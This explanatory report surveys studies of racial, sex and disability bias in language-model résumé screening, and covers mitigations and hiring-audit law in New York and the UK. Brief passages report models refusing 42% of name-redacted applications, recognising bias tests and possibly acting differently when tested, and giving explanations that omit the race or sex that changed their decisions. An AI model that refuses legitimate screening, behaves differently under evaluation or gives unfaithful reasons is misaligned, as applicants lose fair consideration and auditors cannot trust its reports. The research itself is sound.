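Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this experiment to 14 models released from 2023 to 2026. They took 6,006 entry-level job postings from American companies and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a Black name and the other a White name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview. For 13 of the models, the researchers also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs, half with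 Black names and half with White names.

Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the callback gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is the difference between these counts, divided by the total number of pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

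Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the gap. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should divide about equally between the two groups. The test statistic grows as the division becomes less equal:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 practically rules it out.

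The table gives each model's callback gaps in percentage points. Positive figures favour White names or men, and negative figures favour Black names or women. An asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16* | −0.68 |
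| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that clearly favoured White names or men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, and ten of the 12 tested for sex bias favoured women. Three of the smallest gaps (race for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, sex for Gemma 4 31B) are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

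Claude 3 Haiku accepted roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men, although their résumés were the same. A man who missed an interview because of this gap was subject to disparate treatment based on sex, just as a woman would be if the gap were reversed.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap was about the same size as that of human employers. Gao and colleagues call it larger, but they compare it with a figure of 1.6 percentage points, while Kline and colleagues' main estimate is 2.1. The model also accepted 91% of all candidates, a far higher rate than human employers. In relative terms, candidates with Black names therefore received about 2% fewer callbacks than those with White names from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 9% fewer from the companies. However, the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones.

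### How far to trust the reversal

The prompt stated the company, job title, place and date of each posting but did not describe the work. The models also had to answer with a single word, without reasoning first. An employer would normally supply the full job description, and the applicant's name might then affect the model's answer less.

GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,775 racial pairs, or 7% of the total, compared with 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These differences favoured each race about equally often, so the average gap was near zero. Some may be random variation and others may be reactions to particular names, but in each case only one of two equally qualified people got the interview.

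The evidence for a change between generations is also weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because only one model dates from 2023. Another test of GPT-3.5 found the opposite result for sex. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that JobFair, a 2024 study that used real anonymised résumés, found the model biased against men in all three industries tested (healthcare, finance and construction). The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and their prompts and résumés differed. Given these conflicting results, we cannot assume that all early models favoured men.

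There is more evidence that early systems were biased against racial minorities. In *Computer says 'no'* (2023), Lippens had ChatGPT rate invented CVs for 1,920 vacancies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The 18 candidates for each vacancy differed only in the ethnicity and gender their names suggested. According to Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, ChatGPT discriminated more by ethnicity than by sex, mainly in jobs with good conditions or high language requirements.

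### Race and sex together

The widely reported *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, a different kind of model that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) calls the three systems large language models, but unlike a chatbot, they do not follow a recruiter's instructions or write an assessment.

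According to a summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), language models favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men fared worst. The 85% doesn't measure how large the advantage was. The result is a good reason to test recruitment software that searches résumés with embeddings, but it can't be used to predict how a current chatbot will judge an applicant.

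Language models can also treat Black men and Black women differently. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An and colleagues gave résumés names that signalled race and sex, and had OpenAI's GPT score them from 0 to 100. A later version of the study covered more than 360,000 résumés and several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that the models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women.

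A test that looks only at race can miss this pattern. If a model adds two points for Black women and subtracts two for Black men, and there are equal numbers of each, the average racial gap is zero. Gao and colleagues created candidates with every combination of race and sex but report only the overall gap for each trait.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models, most of them newer than the two above, and found no significant interaction between race and sex. They stated each candidate's race and sex outright instead of suggesting them with a name, which may have influenced the result.

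### Scoring one applicant or choosing between two

The form of the question affects how much bias a test finds. Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that neither sex had the stronger CV overall. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's advantage was negligible, and it was not statistically significant for any single model.

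These two results are consistent because a slight preference barely changes a score but can decide the choice between two similar applicants. Suppose a hospital's model has a tiny preference for one of two payroll clerks with equally good résumés. Both may get an 8 if the hospital asks for whole-number scores, but the preferred clerk may win every time if it asks which one is better.

The order of the CVs affected the models' choices more than the gender of the names. The models Rozado tested chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, a 27-point advantage over the second, while a woman's name gave an advantage of about 14 points. One of the 22 models preferred the second CV. If an employer always lists applicants alphabetically, the same people could have an advantage for every vacancy.

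Rozado required models to choose one candidate, but when Castleman and colleagues let models decline to choose between equally qualified candidates, the best ones declined almost every time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) also allowed ties in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models scored applicants, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction.

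In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring decisions, the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The data would also fit a gap of about half a percentage point, which is at least as large as several of the gaps Gao and colleagues found. Position again had a measurable effect, with candidates listed first gaining about 0.11 places in the rankings. That is roughly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

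Two other recent studies also found little bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) confirmed that three current models could recognise real differences in candidate quality, then tested whether weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt or adding language about cultural fit would provoke bias. Bias by race and sex remained very small, although one model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in four models, even against Indian surnames associated with protected castes.

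*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested JEV, a specialised model that makes decisions instead of writing text, on 572 English CVs and still found small biases, particularly when names indicated the candidate's group. The test used only two names per group, so part of the effect may be due to those particular names.

### Tests in which men did better

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found that most of the models they tested favoured men. Using 332,044 real job postings, they asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. Men did best in higher-paid jobs. Women had lower callback rates in male-majority occupations and higher rates in those associated with women. Since the candidates were equally qualified, there was little basis for choosing between them except stereotypes about the job.

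The wording of an advertisement may have a similar effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small open models to rate how well a job suited a candidate. Women got lower ratings when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this penalty. But the job titles changed along with the wording. For example, an advertisement for a regional director used words of the "competitive" kind, while one for a patient care coordinator used words of the "supportive" kind. The main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the job.

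In their test of race, which kept the job titles the same, models rated non-White candidates lower when an advertisement asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style" than when it used inclusive language. An employer that drafts an advertisement with one model and screens applicants with another could introduce this bias without ever mentioning race.

A model can also favour women in hiring and men in pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether they would hire a candidate and, separately, what they would pay. The models hired women about 14% more often than men with the same résumé, but five of the seven offered women less money. Across industries, the pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar. The models also hired 15% to 40% fewer candidates when they had to give a reason. The study comes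 from a 2024 thesis and tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so it doesn't describe current products, but Born and colleagues' newer experiment on salary advice also found lower figures for women.

Most of this research uses English, but the preference for women also appears in Japanese. Hoffstedde and colleagues had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female first names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap was clear for four models but could be due to chance for Llama 3.3 70B. Female names also scored higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. However, the researchers had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert American résumés into the Japanese language and format, so the careers described were still American.

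The table compares the tests of sex by models, task and signal:

| Study | Models | Task | Signal of sex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 13, from 2023 to 2026 | Yes or no to one candidate | Name | One favoured men, ten women, two neither |
| Rozado | 22 | Choose between two CVs | Name | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado | 22 | Score one CV | Name | Negligible gap |
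| Hoffstedde and colleagues | 5 | Score one résumé in Japanese | Name | Women slightly higher |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 7 older models | Hire or not, then set pay | Name or pronouns | Women hired more, usually offered less |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 chatbot-type models | Choose between two résumés | Stated sex | Women chosen 13% more often |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Several mid-sized open models | Choose between equally qualified candidates | Described as male or female | Mostly men |
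| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | 6 small open models | Rate how well a job suits a candidate | Stated sex | Women lower under "competitive" wording |

The studies differ in several ways, so the table can't show which difference caused which result. Rozado's two experiments are the cleanest comparison, because they used the same models and CVs and changed only the task. Stronger signals of gender may also affect the results. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the share of women chosen rose from 56.9% to 58.9%.

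### Why newer models may favour women and Black applicants

The most common explanation is that post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid discriminatory answers, overcorrects for stereotypes the model learned from general text. Gao et al. and Hoffstedde et al. both consider this likely, but neither group compared models before and after post-training.

Wang and colleagues did make that comparison, which makes theirs the best evidence on the cause. For ten models, they tested the version before post-training and the version after it. Each version chose between two candidates with different qualifications, in 400 pairs for each of 177 occupations. A block of text in each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and whether they had a disability. The reported effects imply roughly these differences in how often the models chose each group:

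| Group | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black candidates compared with White | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled candidates compared with non-disabled | 3% less often | 8% less often |

Post-training therefore caused most of the preference for women and Black candidates in these models. The models already leaned slightly in that direction before post-training, which doesn't fit the idea that post-training reversed a bias learned from general text. GPT-3.5 was not tested, so its preference for men and White names in Gao and colleagues' study remains unexplained.

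The models also gave little weight to qualifications before post-training. Afterwards, the weights on qualifications were 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, and those on being a woman or being Black were about five times as large. Much of the increase in bias may therefore have come from the models learning to compare candidates at all, with only the remainder specific to sex and race.

Post-training did not help disabled candidates, and Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully public data. In the safety part of that data, disability appeared in 4.6% of examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples supporting equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender. These differences are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is a correlation in one model family. A stronger test would be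 to retrain the model on a more balanced set of examples and see whether the penalty for disabled candidates shrinks.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their models what each request was for. When four candidates had identical applications, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' quality, the figure fell to 2%. The disguised version still showed no clear demographic gap, so recognition can't explain the lack of bias in that study. Recognition could have affected other studies that used identical résumés or stated race and sex outright.

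Stereotypes about occupations explain some of the remaining differences. Even in Rozado's experiment, where women did better in every profession, their advantage was larger in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48). But stereotypes don't explain why Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that men did best in higher-paid jobs, while Wang and colleagues found that women's advantage grew with pay.

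Gao and colleagues suggest that both reversals have a single cause, because models that favour Black names also tend to favour women. Their published gaps support this only weakly. The correlation between the two preferences across the 13 models is about 0.3, and it disappears when GPT-3.5 Turbo is left out. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women but no clear racial gap. The two preferences may therefore have partly separate causes, and correcting one would not necessarily correct the other.

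### What name tests miss

Names indicate little about age or disability. Kline and colleagues found that human employers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to contact applicants over 40 when graduation dates revealed their age. In *Minimal But Conditional*, models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference resulted from how the study constructed the résumés. In Wang and colleagues' overall results, disabled candidates were the only protected group to face a clear penalty, which a test that changed only names would have missed.

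A paired test also holds the rest of the résumé constant, although real men and women often have different careers. A tool that marks down career breaks would treat John and Jane equally when both have one, so a paired test would miss its disparate impact on women. Detecting that impact requires data on real applicants.

In the Japanese study, removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap between men and women, but the two résumés were then identical, so nothing remained to cause a gap. Real résumés still contain proxies for gender and race after the names are removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that languages, hobbies and volunteering could still lead to demographic bias in anonymised résumés in Singapore.

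Most of these studies prompt a model directly. A commercial screening product adds the vendor's instructions and may use other software to filter or rank applicants. These additions could create a gap that the model didn't show in a researcher's test, or remove one that it did. Vendors also replace their models, and an employer needs a new test each time because the results can change. In Gao and colleagues' test, the gender gap went from 1.85 points in favour of women with GPT-4o-mini to no clear gap with GPT-5.4-mini.

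A small gap can also matter more when many employers use the same model. An applicant rejected by a biased recruiter can apply to a company with a fairer one, but may meet the same bias again if both companies use the same model. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines this problem by testing signals of race, sex and age together, so it can cover older applicants whom name tests overlook.

A callback is only an early step towards a job. A recruiter may overrule the model, and the interview may introduce a different bias. Zhao and Wei argue that evidence about pairs of profiles can't support claims about hiring outcomes without further data. To find out whether a tool changes who gets hired, an employer would have to follow real applicants from screening to final offer, ideally with some randomly assigned to a process without the tool.

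## Reducing bias and auditing for it

Vendors and employers can try to remove a gap between groups by changing a language model's input, its instructions, or how it processes the text. In experiments, removing names and editing the model internally reduced the measured gaps, while instructions to be fair often failed. Each remedy still needs to be checked on real applicants. New York City requires a yearly bias audit for some hiring tools, but the audits measure only part of the problem and few employers have published one.

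### Removing names

Software can replace the name on a résumé with a placeholder before the language model processes it. In the Japanese study, Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-source program that detects personal information, which found every name. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications that contained a placeholder, apparently because of its safety filter. An employer that didn't notice the refusals could lose those applicants without evaluating them.

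Removing names also leaves other clues to race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised IT résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. An employer could also delete colleges, but would lose relevant information for some jobs.

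### Telling the model to be fair

Employers can easily tell a model to ignore sex and race, even if they can't modify the model itself. Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and judge only skills, experience and achievements. Women's average advantage fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap became statistically significant only after the researchers added the instruction. They tested only one wording, so another might work better.

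Gerszberg and colleagues tested two prompt additions on older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One was a sentence about fairness and the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the other was a request for reasons. Neither consistently reduced bias. Both worked best on pay, where the models mostly favoured men, but they did not remove the gap.

Earlier researchers had found that anti-bias instructions worked well. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this was because the tests were too simple. They tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With a basic prompt, the instructions kept racial gaps close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

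When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the instructions. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps by sex were generally smaller and favoured women. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. None of its explanations mentioned either trait, so a recruiter would not have detected the bias by reading them.

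These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts did not include detailed job descriptions. The newer models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study showed no clear demographic gap. Still, the results give employers good reason to test the exact prompt they use, including the company description, instead of relying on a vendor's test of a simpler one.

### Fixed criteria and random order

An employer can also give the model a fixed scoring guide. For the payroll job, the hospital might award two points for three years of payroll experience and one for a bookkeeping certificate. This leaves less room for scoring on a general impression, and a recruiter can check each point against the résumé.

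There is little evidence that fixed criteria reduce bias. Hoffstedde and colleagues had their models score four set categories, including role relevance and professional experience, and women still received higher overall scores than men. But the researchers didn't define what earned a 6 or a 7, so more specific criteria might work better. Scoring criteria also help only if the model reads the résumé correctly, and one of the models Roy and colleagues tested overlooked most missing qualifications.

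Randomising the order of candidates addresses a different problem. In Rozado's experiment, models chose the first of two CVs 63.5% of the time. If software decides the order at random, each of two equal candidates has the same overall chance:

0.5 × 63.5% + 0.5 × 36.5% = 50%

But the order of the candidates can still determine the result of any single comparison. Running each comparison in both orders is safer, though it doubles the number of queries. Neither method removes a preference for one sex. Rozado found such a preference even though the models were given every pair in both orders.

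### Editing the model's internal representation

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes it. Information about race or sex often lies along a particular direction in these numbers, much as north lies along a direction on a map. Karvonen and Marks found these directions and removed the differences along them, using a method called affine concept editing:

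1. They ran the model on invented texts about people of different races and averaged the activations for White and for Black people.
2. The difference between the two averages, after scaling, gave the direction for race, u.
3. They calculated the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. When the model read a new résumé, they moved its activations, v, to the midpoint:

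v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the résumé's position along the direction for race. Suppose the average position is 3 for White people and 1 for Black people, so the midpoint is 2. The formula moves résumés at 2.8 and 1.1 to exactly 2 and changes them only along this direction. The researchers did the same for sex, in every layer of the model.

In four open models, the edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every realistic test, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the bias caused by college names, even though the researchers had calculated the directions from separate texts that did not mention those colleges. This suggests that the models were reacting at least partly to race, not only to the colleges' prestige.

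The edited models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 points lower on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. That is a small loss, but MMLU does not measure how well a model selects job candidates. Zhao and Wei reviewed 40 works on AI recruitment and found none that evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a vendor that runs an open model can use it but a hospital that sends résumés to ChatGPT can't. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and men and women, so age and disability would need to be studied separately.

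### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Auditors usually compare groups with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the hospital selects 15% of women and 20% of men, the ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Under guidelines that American federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is not the legal definition of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency dealing with workplace discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

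When a group is small, selecting one more person can change whether an employer passes. If the hospital selects 3 of 20 women and 4 of 20 men, the ratio is again 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

The four-fifths rule can miss a bias that affects many people in a large applicant pool. Suppose a model passes 50% of men and 48.1% of women with identical résumés. The ratio is 0.481 / 0.50 = 0.96, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. But out of 10,000 women, 190 fewer pass than out of 10,000 men with the same résumés, and the only possible reason is their sex. Gao and colleagues found a gap of about this size for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The four-fifths rule screens for disparate impact, but this is disparate treatment, which a paired-résumé test can detect.

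The ratio is also a weak test when a tool passes nearly everyone. If it passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, even though the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen applicants or to assess employees for promotion in the city. The definition covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so it can include language models. But the tool must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to three situations:

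- The employer relies only on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had supported.

A hospital that gives an AI score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight could therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply.

A covered employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor can leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require audits for age or disability.

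Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. If the hospital interviews the top 30 of its 300 applicants, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1, even though nearly all of the top 30 are men.

The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the rates, the ratios and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and what qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. However, the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

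### What employers have published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each can decide for itself whether its tool is covered. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers argue that publishing evidence of bias could invite lawsuits, and that lawyers may consider it safer not to comply. The researchers concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it.

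Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios they collected were above 0.8, because those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 4% of them fall below 0.8, an average report contains about one low ratio.

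All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

Missing data make the results much less certain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates for a group by assuming that all of the unknown applicants belonged to it:

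selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and the sex of another 30 applicants is unknown. If those 30 were all women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 / 130 = 35% and the ratio would be 0.69. If they were all women it selected, the ratio would be 1.15. For 70% of the published ratios with enough information, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. That value rests on an extreme assumption, and the share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

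Even a complete audit may not describe the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much comes from that employer. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which provide no evidence about how the tool treats real people.

### The comptroller's review of enforcement

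The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about these tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

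The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those to handle complaints better and check audits more closely. But it declined to look systematically for unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts Local Law 144 audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. Applicants rarely know enough about a hiring tool to complain, so enforcement that relies on complaints will probably continue to miss most violations.

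### The UK regulator's audits of vendors

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), carried out voluntary audits of companies that develop and supply recruitment tools. Its auditors interviewed staff and reviewed design documents and policies. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), describes tools for finding, screening and assessing candidates. The audits excluded generative AI, but several of the problems they found could arise with any screening product.

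Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One vendor launched its tool without formally testing its accuracy, relying on it being "at least better than random". Many vendors checked for bias and used the four-fifths rule as a minimum, but several guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from their names. The regulator found these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias.

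When an audit uses software to guess applicants' demographic groups, wrong guesses usually make a gap in selection rates look smaller. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a hiring tool selects 20% of the men and 15% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.75. If the software mislabels one in five applicants of each sex, a fifth of the people in each labeled group belong to the other sex. The measured selection rates become 19% for men and 16% for women, and the ratio rises to 0.84, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule even though its decisions have not changed.

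The ICO recommended asking candidates directly for the demographic information needed to check for bias. One vendor already did this with an optional survey after its assessments. EU law allows sensitive data to be used for bias checks under certain conditions.

The ICO made 296 recommendations, on privacy as well as fairness. The companies accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest. In its announcement, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies implemented the recommended actions. The full report says only that the ICO followed up with certain companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had worked towards implementing the recommendations. The ICO published no selection rates for men and women before and after the changes, so the effect on applicants is unknown.

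In March 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a follow-up report on employers, based on evidence from more than 30 of them. Many did not recognise that they were making automated decisions and therefore lacked safeguards such as bias monitoring, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). A vendor's bias checks can't fully replace monitoring by the employer, because the employer chooses the criteria and cut-offs.

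### An audit of a whole recruitment process

Small gaps can compound over several stages. If women's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a whole recruitment process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. The service's analysts searched for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, reviewed the results and sent shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking one candidate to one vacancy. The process did not use generative AI.

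Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The shortlisting rates were less equal:

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
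| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women therefore did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, and worse for better-paid and full-time ones. The last row shows why an audit should check combinations of traits. People aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, so a check of age alone would not have revealed that women of that age were shortlisted much less often than men.

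The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. The service may have excluded them or failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. An impact ratio can't reveal such a gap because it compares only people in the data.

Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing organisation Eticas, argues that this system would have appeared fair in a check limited to overall results. That is true of the hiring figures, but part of the contrast comes from comparing shortlisting with hiring. Men also had higher shortlisting rates overall, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022. The hiring figures are also less reliable, because Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist.

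The narrowing gap is a reason to repeat audits, since one from 2017 would have been misleading about the system five years later. The change doesn't necessarily mean that the process became fairer. Shortlisting rates for both sexes fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, perhaps because more people applied for each vacancy.

The audit also can't establish what caused the gaps. The records did not include skills or experience, and 24% of candidates did not state their gender. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did or which search terms they used. The vendor did not disclose how its software ranked people, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the software from those of the analysts' choices.

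## What applicants and employees are told about an AI's part in a decision

An auditor with five years of Barcelona's records couldn't separate the software's effect from the analysts' choices, and a rejected applicant has even less information, usually just one email. Employers, vendors and regulators all talk about making such decisions transparent, but they may mean any of four things, each useful to an applicant in a different way.

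### Four kinds of transparency

Suppose the hospital rejects an applicant for its payroll job after a language model scores her résumé.

| What the hospital discloses | Example | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses AI | A line about automated scoring on the application page | Ask for a person to read her résumé |
| The data and criteria | The facts the software extracted from her résumé and the qualifications it scored | Correct a wrong fact or object to an irrelevant criterion |
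| The reason for this decision | "Less than two years of payroll experience" | Dispute the reason, or gain the experience before applying again |
| The tool itself, to outside examiners | A regulator runs test résumés through it | Little in her own case, but the results may support a complaint |

New York City employers must give candidates ten business days' notice before using a covered tool (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026), but notice alone gives applicants very little basis for challenging a decision. California finalised rules on automated decisions in 2025 (Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

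The same distinctions matter to a clerk whose manager drafts her appraisal with a chatbot. If she knows the manager used a chatbot, she can read the appraisal more carefully. If she also sees the manager's notes, she can find an achievement the model invented or a complaint it softened.

One applicant's file can't show whether a tool treats women worse than men, because finding that out requires testing the tool on many résumés or seeing the results for all applicants.

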